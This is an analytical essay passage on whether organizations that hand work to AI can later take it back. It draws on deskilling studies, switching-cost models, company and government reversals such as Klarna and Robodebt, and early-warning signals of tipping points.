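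### Do people regain their skills?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel called polyps. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI that highlights possible polyps. They compared 1,443 examinations that the doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of examinations in which the doctors found an adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

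Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats this result as a signal that needs confirmation, because something else may have changed between the two periods. The doctors were also still using AI for other patients, so the study could not show whether their skill would have returned if they had stopped using it entirely.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

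| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's performance changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may have been temporary. Their results are compatible with this, but they did not measure how well the doctors performed without AI during the middle phase, so they cannot tell whether skill fell and recovered or never fell.

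The trial is fairly good evidence against a large and lasting loss among experienced doctors. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 27%. In Norway, the estimated change for experienced doctors ranges from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. The comparison is rough because the Norwegian range does not adjust for differences between patients and the two studies counted different polyps.

The less experienced doctors are harder to judge. On average, 17 months separated their first and last phases, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues see the same difficulty in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found no decline in unassisted detection after AI was introduced.

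Studies of students and programmers have found that AI can keep people from learning in the first place. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that gave nearly a thousand high school students different kinds of help with mathematics. It took place in Turkey over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost. Students who practised with a standard chatbot got grades 48% higher than those without AI, but once they lost access, their grades were 17% lower than those of students who had never had it. A version with safeguards for learning raised practice grades by 127% and mostly avoided the later harm. The experiment ended too soon to show whether the students who had fallen behind caught up.

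Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers, mostly junior engineers, to learn an unfamiliar software library. Half of them had an AI assistant. The AI group was not significantly faster, and it scored about 4 points lower on a 27-point quiz afterwards, with the largest gap in finding errors in code. Participants who asked the AI for explanations tended to do better than those who only had it write code. The quiz came minutes after the task, so this study also did not measure recovery.

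The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes this failure to learn from deskilling, in which experts get worse because they stop practising. To take work back from AI, an out-of-practice expert may need only a refresher, but a beginner who never learned the skill needs full training and someone to provide it.

A study of hysteresis would have to test people's unaided skill before they start using AI, while they are using it, and several times after they stop. If their skill eventually returned to its old level, there would be only one stable level of skill without AI, even if recovery took years. None of these studies shows that people's skill stays lower after a long period without AI.

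### How switching costs create hysteresis

Even if people kept all their skills, an organization would have to pay to take work back. It might have to recruit staff, rewrite procedures and cancel a contract. The economist Avinash Dixit showed in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) that such costs can cause hysteresis by themselves.

Suppose a firm pays $10 million to delegate a function to AI and $30 million to return it to people. The firm discounts the future at 10% a year, so a gain of $1 million every year is worth $10 million today. If the firm expects conditions to stay as they are, it delegates when it would gain more than $1 million a year from using AI. Once it has delegated, it returns the work to people only when it is losing more than $3 million a year from using AI. Between a loss of $3 million and a gain of $1 million a year, the firm keeps doing whatever it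 did before.

Uncertainty widens the range, because a firm that waits may avoid a switch it would later regret. Suppose the yearly gain drifts at random, typically by $1 million in a year. In a simple version of Dixit's model with the same costs, the firm delegates only when the gain reaches about $3.1 million, and takes the work back only when the loss reaches about $5.1 million.

Optimism about AI makes firms even slower to take work back. If the firm expects better models to shrink its loss by a fifth every year, taking work back pays only when the current loss is above $9 million. Firms that expect a new model to solve their problems may therefore put up with poor results for a long time.

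Now consider many firms that ignore one another. They all face the same switching costs and expect conditions to last, but their yearly gains from AI vary, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1 million. The table shows what happens as the average gain rises from a very low level, and if it later falls from a very high one.

| Average yearly gain from AI | Share delegating on the way up | Share delegating on the way down |
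|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 84% | almost 100% |
| $1 million | 50% | almost 100% |
| 0 | 16% | almost 100% |
| −$1 million | 2% | 98% |
| −$2 million | 0.1% | 84% |
| −$3 million | almost 0 | 50% |
| −$4 million | almost 0 | 16% |

The delegation share traces a wide loop, much as it does in the conformity model, but here each firm has two stable states and the group as a whole does not. At an average gain of zero, the share can stay at any level between 16% and almost 100%, and it has no particular level to which it recovers after a disturbance. If a scandal made a twentieth of the firms return to human work, most of them would stay there, and the other firms would have no reason to follow them or to draw them back to AI.

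A government that wanted to reverse delegation would therefore need a different policy in each case. If a firm loses $1 million a year by using AI, and returning is worth $10 million to it but costs $30 million, it would need a single payment of just over $20 million to return. Paying ten such firms would bring back only those ten. In the conformity model, paying enough firms to carry the group past the ridge would also bring back most of the rest without paying them.

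### Companies that brought people back

The reversals reported so far give some idea of how hard it is to take work back, though several involved hiring people without taking much work away from AI. The most famous example is Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In February 2024, it announced that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also laid off workers and paused hiring.

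In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost and ended up with lower quality. According to CX Dive, Klarna wanted customers to always be able to reach a person, and started a pilot with remote workers on flexible hours. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Siemiatkowski hoped these workers would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna employed through outside contractors, so the new recruits would largely take over from other people.

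Klarna's AI still handled two thirds of inquiries at the time. In its third-quarter results for 2025, the company said the AI did the work of 853 agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, CX Dive reported. It also said customers were as satisfied with the AI as with human agents, which is hard to reconcile with Siemiatkowski's earlier explanation. In early 2026, Siemiatkowski expected Klarna's workforce to shrink from 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030 as people left, according to Fortune (2026). Klarna restored some access to human agents, but nothing suggests that its delegation share fell for long.

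Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a clearer reversal on a much smaller scale. The bank introduced an AI voice bot in June 2025 and announced in July that it would cut 45 customer service jobs. It had claimed that the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*. The workers' union said that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August, the bank withdrew the cuts, apologized and told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that it had not considered "all relevant business considerations".

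The affected employees could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or still take redundancy. Because so little time had passed, the bank did not have to recruit or train replacements. In terms of Dixit's model, going back cost the bank almost nothing, so even a small loss was reason enough to do it.

Ford had to rebuild expertise that it had partly lost. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Ford hired 350 veteran engineers over three years, some of them former employees and others from suppliers. They train younger engineers, review designs every week and reprogram AI tools that performed badly. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said that some of the most experienced engineers had left before the company could use their knowledge in its automated systems (*Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough*, MIT Sloan Management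 Review Middle East).

Ford has since risen from tenth to first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality. It credits both its engineers and its AI, which still inspects parts at 33 plants. The case shows that a large company can recover lost expertise while it can still hire experienced people, but not that Ford delegates less than before.

### How common are reversals?

Survey results vary widely. In February 2026, Careerminds, which helps laid-off workers find new jobs, polled 600 HR professionals whose organizations had made layoffs in the previous year. According to HCAMag's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*, 33% of organizations with AI-related layoffs had rehired for a quarter to a half of the roles, and another 36% for more than half. The Washington Times (2026) adds that about a third of employers spent more on restaffing than they had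 saved from the cuts.

The staffing company Robert Half found fewer reversals when it surveyed 1,365 hiring managers in Canada. Among employers that cut jobs during early AI adoption, 34% had restored the same or very similar positions, as HCAMag's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* reports. Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* lists their reasons, and managers could give more than one:

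- 38% said that AI needed more human oversight than expected.
- 38% said that demand for their products or services had grown.
- 37% said that the roles involved relationships that AI could not replicate.
- 36% said that the roles required knowledge of the organization that AI could not replace.
- 35% said that productivity had risen less than expected.

A company that hires because demand has grown, or to check what AI produces, may not have taken any work back from AI. Both surveys count jobs and don't measure the delegation share. Careerminds and Robert Half also sell services to employers that change their workforce, so they have an interest in the subject.

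Gartner (2026), a research company, predicts that by 2027 half of the companies that blamed AI for job cuts will rehire people for similar work under different job titles. This is a forecast, so it doesn't count as evidence of actual reversals. In Gartner's October 2025 survey of 321 customer service leaders, only 20% had reduced the number of human agents because of AI, so most had no cuts to reverse.

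News coverage is no guide to how often companies take work back from AI either, because a company that replaces a department and is happy with the result has little to announce a year later, while an embarrassing reversal makes a good story.

### What governments have taken back

Governments have a longer record of contracting work out and taking it back. In *Privatization and Its Reverse* (2004), Amir Hefetz and Mildred Warner compared surveys of American local governments from 1992 and 1997 and found that governments commonly brought contracted services back in-house, although new contracting out was more common. In later surveys, local governments most often gave poor quality and disappointing savings as their reasons for bringing services back.

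This shows that public bodies can reverse even formal, long-standing arrangements. However, contracting out usually leaves the skill with people. A city that ends a contract for refuse collection can hire the contractor's drivers, who already know the job. If AI has done a job for ten years, there may be no such workers to hire.

Governments have also withdrawn automated systems. In August 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to set school-leaving grades after the government cancelled exams because of the pandemic. The model lowered about 39% of the grades that teachers had proposed. Four days after publishing the results, Ofqual responded to an outcry by letting students have their teachers' grades if these were higher. It could act quickly because it already had teachers' grades for every student.

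Australia took years to abandon Robodebt, a scheme that used averaged income data to demand money from welfare recipients, with little human checking. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in late 2019, while it faced a court challenge, and in 2020 promised to refund more than A$700 million. Stopping was hard partly because it meant admitting that past demands had been unlawful. Each new demand made stopping harder, even if officials still knew how to check a case by hand.

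Neither system was the kind of AI that organizations are adopting now, but both cases are relevant to how hard it is to take work back. Taking it back stays easy when there is a working alternative, and can get harder as past decisions accumulate.

### Why later returns may cost more

Most of the corporate reversals came soon after delegation. Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision within weeks, and Klarna within about 15 months. These reversals show that organizations can take back some work while staff, skills and records remain. They provide little evidence about what happens after ten years, because no company has used today's AI for that long.

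In the earlier example, the firm returns to human work when its yearly loss exceeds a tenth of the cost of returning. If that cost is $5 million soon after delegation, the firm returns once it loses more than $500,000 a year. If the cost later grows to $100 million, the firm keeps using AI until it loses more than $10 million a year. Delegation can thus become harder to reverse, and in the extreme case irreversible, even if AI gets no better and no other firm adopts it.

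Taking work back can become harder without anyone deciding to give up the ability to do so. Siemiatkowski said about 20% of Klarna's employees leave each year. If everyone is equally likely to leave, about two thirds of the people who know how the company works today will be gone in five years. New employees can learn the work only if they get to do some of it. If they practise the way the AI group in Shen and Tamkin's study did, a fully staffed firm could have nobody able to take over the work.

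The cost of taking work back may also depend on how many other firms have delegated. Ford could hire engineers from its suppliers, but only because those suppliers had kept experienced people. Suppose a return costs $30 million when no other firm has delegated and rises steadily to $60 million when all have, because experienced workers become scarce. A firm that loses $4 million a year by using AI then returns only if fewer than a third of the others have delegated, and otherwise keeps AI despite the loss. Each firm's choice would then affect the others' switching costs, and a first wave of returns could make later ones cheaper by creating jobs in which people relearn the work. Nobody seems to have measured whether the cost of return rises as other firms delegate, or by how much.

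## Would delegation slow down before it tipped?

Suppose a sector does have two stable levels of delegation, perhaps because returning work to people costs more once other firms have delegated. Slower recovery would give a useful warning only if conditions changed slowly compared with the sector's response, no large shock came first, and someone was watching that sector separately. The speed of AI development makes the first condition hard to meet.

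### When the driver outruns the system

The recovery rates in the earlier models assume that AI's quality and price stay constant while the system settles. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, cite the condition that a coming fold can be detected only if the driver drifts much more slowly than the system's slowest recovery. They add that there is no general reason to expect such slow drift. The condition always fails close to a fold, because the recovery rate approaches zero while the driver keeps moving.

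To see what happens then, let the margin m in the fold equation fall at a steady speed ε and reach zero at time 0:

dx/dt = −εt − x²

If time is measured in units of ε^(−1/3) and x in units of ε^(1/3), ε drops out of the equation. Every steady driver therefore produces the same path, stretched or compressed. Peters, Le Berre and Pomeau (2012), in *Prediction of catastrophes*, solved this equation (with the sign of x reversed) and found that the jump comes 2.34 of these time units after the fold:

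delay = 2.34 ε^(−1/3)

During the delay, the driver moves 2.34 ε^(2/3) past the fold. A driver that moves 1,000 times faster cuts the delay to a tenth but travels 100 times as far past the fold before the jump.

The same solution gives a recovery rate of about 1.46 ε^(1/3) when the driver passes the fold. The rate is above zero because the system lags behind its stable state and has not yet reached the point where the rate is zero. When ε is 0.001, the rate drops from 2 at m = 1 to 0.15 at the fold, which an observer might notice. When ε is 0.1, the rate at the fold is still 0.68.

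The conformity model can express this in years. Suppose bJ is again 1.5 and bh starts at 0, where 7% of organizations delegate and a disturbance shrinks by half in 1.1 years. AI's advantage then grows at a steady pace and keeps growing past the fold.

| Time for AI's advantage to reach the fold | Share delegating at that moment | Time until a disturbance halves, at that moment's rate | Further time until half delegate |
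|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely long | 21% | never | extremely long |
| 20 years | 14% | 3 years | about 10 years |
| 2 years | 9% | 1.8 years | about 4 years |

In the bottom row, the approach to the fold takes little longer than a disturbance takes to shrink by half, so an observer could hardly time one recovery, let alone compare several. Even 20 years may be too short to detect the slowdown, because the autocorrelation of yearly readings would rise from about 0.55 to 0.80, while an estimate from ten readings has a standard error of 0.2 to 0.3.

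More frequent readings stop helping once they come faster than the system responds, as van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021) note in *No warning for slow transitions*. In their simulations of harvested populations, lakes and tree cover, slow systems gave weaker warnings than fast ones even with the same number of data points. Warnings were also weaker when the driver changed faster. They add that when a system is slow, there may be time to reverse the driver after it has passed the fold. In the bottom row of the table, a new tax or rule that made AI less attractive could still stop the transition a year or two after the fold.

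Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, tested the effect of the driver's speed using a heated tube that suddenly starts to roar. When they raised the heat very slowly, the roar began at about 600 watts. At one of their faster settings, it began roughly 470 watts higher. Autocorrelation rose well before the roar, but the warning time shrank as the heating sped up. Variance rose only at about the time the roar began. Peters and colleagues found much the same in a slowly stretching solder wire, whose fluctuations became slower before every sudden slip. In their model, variance rose too late to help when the noise was small. These are favourable cases, with fast sensors and repeatable experiments.

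Organizations also tend to decide at intervals, and a system that moves in large steps can overshoot its stable state and tip before the driver reaches the fold (Chu, Lin and Tsai, 2023, *Slow Passage through a Saddle-Node Bifurcation in Discrete Dynamical Systems*). This could happen if organizations overreacted each year to last year's results.

### Twelve-week models and yearly budgets

Leading AI models change much faster than most organizations' plans do. In Zhang and colleagues' OpenRouter data, which run to October 2026, a leading version typically lost half its revenue share within twelve weeks.

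Budgets usually last a year. The US government's 2027 fiscal year began on October 1, 2026, and a model that led the market on that day would typically lose half its share before the end of December. Contracts can last longer, and staffing changes even more slowly. At Klarna's rate of departures in early 2026, it would take three years for half the workforce to leave.

The speed of the driver depends on how much closer each new model brings a sector to the fold, as well as on how often new models appear. Suppose a new leading model appears every twelve weeks. If each one closes a tenth of the original distance, the sector reaches the fold in a little over two years, much as in the bottom row of the table. If each closes a hundredth, it takes 23 years. Nobody seems to have measured the distance to the fold for any sector.

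Some uses of AI can change quickly. A programmer can start or stop using an assistant in an afternoon, so recovery from a disturbance might take days, and the driver would change slowly by comparison. A ministry that has dismissed its caseworkers can't respond nearly as fast. Slowing down would therefore be hardest to observe in the decisions that are hardest to reverse.

### Shocks, noise and speed

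A system can also tip without its driver reaching a fold. Ashwin and colleagues distinguish tipping by noise, in which random fluctuations push the system out of its stable state, from tipping by rate, in which the stable state moves too fast for the system to follow.

Noise alone could tip a group of ten government agencies in the conformity model with bh at 0.15, where the low stable share is 12% and the ridge is at 34%. If all ten review their choice on the same day each year, each has a 12% chance of choosing AI, and the chance that at least four choose it is about 2.4%. That would put the group at 40% or more, above the ridge, where the share tends to keep rising. Because nothing outside the group has changed, the recovery rate does not trend downward beforehand. *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) describes such noise-driven transitions as fundamentally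 unpredictable.

Recovery can even speed up as this danger grows. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (2019) gives an ecological example in which a changing condition makes a basin of attraction narrower and steeper. Variance and autocorrelation fall as a result, even though a smaller shock can now push the system out.

For tipping by rate, let x be the skill of a hospital's staff and c the level that modern work demands. Adapting an example from Ashwin and colleagues, suppose:

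dx/dt = m − (x − c)²

If c is fixed, skill is stable at c + √m, and the staff give up trying to keep pace if it falls below c − √m. Now let c rise at speed r because new AI systems keep changing the work. The gap y = x − c follows:

dy/dt = (m − r) − y²

The moving target uses up part of the margin. With m = 1, staff can keep up as long as r is below 1. Above that they fall ever further behind, even though a stable level of skill exists at every moment and the recovery rate with c held fixed is always 2. If r rose gradually, an observer would see recovery slow down, with the rate falling from 2 at r = 0 to 1 at r = 0.75. If a new generation of AI raised r from 0 to 1.5 at once, the observer would see no gradual slowing.

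Large shocks differ in how long they must last to tip delegation. At bh = 0.10 in the conformity model, 10% of organizations delegate and the ridge is at 40%. Suppose a recession makes firms so eager to save wages that bh rises to 0.5. The share would take about 2.4 years to pass 40%, so it would fall back after a two-year recession but not after a three-year one. A mandate that immediately pushed the share above 40% would have the same lasting effect as the three-year recession. A much better model that permanently raised bh to 0.25 would remove the low state. Just before any of these shocks, a small disturbance would still halve in 1.5 years.

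### What an average can hide

Even if a sector slows down before it tips, as theory predicts, the slowdown may not be visible in national statistics. Suppose an economy has 20 equally large sectors, and a different sector jumps from 10% delegation to 90% each year. The national share then rises by a steady four percentage points a year.

Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, describe a similar contrast in bundles of fibres that share a load, a model with the same structure as Granovetter's. If the fibres are equally strong, the first few breaks can make the whole bundle fail with no growing cascades beforehand. If their strengths vary moderately, cascades grow before the collapse. If they vary widely, damage builds up gradually and there is no single threshold. Hagstrom and Levin's proposal to watch for growing cascades would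 therefore suit only some sectors.

The average also dilutes the signal. Take ten equally large sectors that receive separate shocks of equal size, and let one of them slow from a recovery rate of 2 to 0.2:

| Measured in | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| The slowing sector | rises from 0.14 to 0.82 | triples |
| All ten, separate shocks | rises from 0.14 to 0.31 | rises by 20% |
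| All ten, the same shocks | rises from 0.14 to 0.22 | rises by 4% |

The last row probably fits AI better, because a new model or a price cut reaches every sector at once. Averages can also mislead in the other direction. If slow-moving government agencies make up a growing share of a survey, the total becomes more sluggish without any agency or firm losing stability.

Comparing sectors at a single moment would not require a long record. But *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (2026) points out that the members of a social network differ, and may settle in different states even when no transition is near. A wide spread of delegation shares across sectors is therefore not enough to signal a coming transition.

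### Tests on tweets, shares and cars

Tests in social systems have given mixed results, and researchers in the following studies did not know the threshold independently of the data. In *Critical Transitions in Social Network Activity*, Kuehn, Martens and Romero (2013) analysed some 477 million tweets from the second half of 2009 and chose events with known dates. Variance and autocorrelation in the use of relevant hashtags rose before Halloween, Thanksgiving and Christmas, but neither rose before the sudden death of Michael Jackson, an outside shock.

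Kuehn and colleagues present this as a proof of principle. It is weak evidence that the indicators can warn of unknown events, because people knew the holidays were coming and were already tweeting about them. The choice of hashtag also mattered. For "trick", which peaks at Halloween because of trick-or-treating, the indicators rose only just before the peak. A stricter test would include hashtags that became popular without ever spiking.

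Slowing down fails more clearly as a warning sign for financial crashes. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, found no slowing before crashes in three US and two European stock indices. They suggest that crashes are not critical transitions, though rising variability might still be a sign of danger. Markets could also have two states and move between them because of shocks, in which case this test would also find no slowing.

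The most relevant test concerns the adoption of electric cars. In *Evidence of a cascading positive tipping point towards electric vehicles*, Mercure, Lam and colleagues (2025) studied combustion cars' monthly share of sales up to the start of 2020, when it began to fall abruptly in Europe and China. They removed the long-term trend and calculated autocorrelation and variance over a moving 66-month window. Both rose strongly in China and in the combined data for Germany, Britain and France. They found no consistent signal in the United States, where no abrupt fall followed.

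This pattern would be expected before a tipping point, but it has other possible explanations. When almost nobody buys electric cars, the share of combustion cars is close to 100% and has little room to vary, so its variance can rise simply because electric cars have begun to sell. Slowing also occurs just before a new technology takes off in the logistic equation, which never has two stable states. Tighter EU limits on the emissions of new cars took effect in 2020 and could have caused a sudden fall in the combustion share without any tipping point. Mercure and colleagues infer two stable states partly from their own simulation model, and they acknowledge that policy can influence the indicators. One comparison market is also too few to show how often such a signal would be a false alarm.

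### When to believe a warning

A warning about delegation would be much more credible if researchers timed the recovery from known disturbances, as *A method to identify positive tipping points to accelerate low-carbon transitions* suggests. For instance, researchers could time how quickly organizations go back to human work when a free trial of an AI system ends. They could also measure how stable heavy delegation is by timing how quickly people hand work back to the AI after an outage makes them do it themselves for a day.

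Suppose that after similar trials in successive years, insurers took two weeks, then four, then eight to halve their extra use of AI. I would take that as a serious warning under these conditions:

- Similar insurers with different histories stay at different levels of delegation while facing the same prices and models. Without this, the slowing could precede a smooth and reversible rise.
- AI's advantage changes little in the weeks that a recovery takes, and no new model arrives in the middle of one.
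- Contracts and review dates have stayed the same, since longer contracts also delay a return.
- Recovery has not slowed equally in a comparable industry that has no reason to be near a fold.
- The researchers chose the indicator and the alarm level beforehand, and know how often the same rule raised an alarm in industries that did not tip.

Even if a warning met all of these conditions, nobody could tell from it when the tipping would happen, because that also depends on how fast AI improves from then on. Insurers could also tip after a recession or the release of a much better model, even if recovery had stayed fast.
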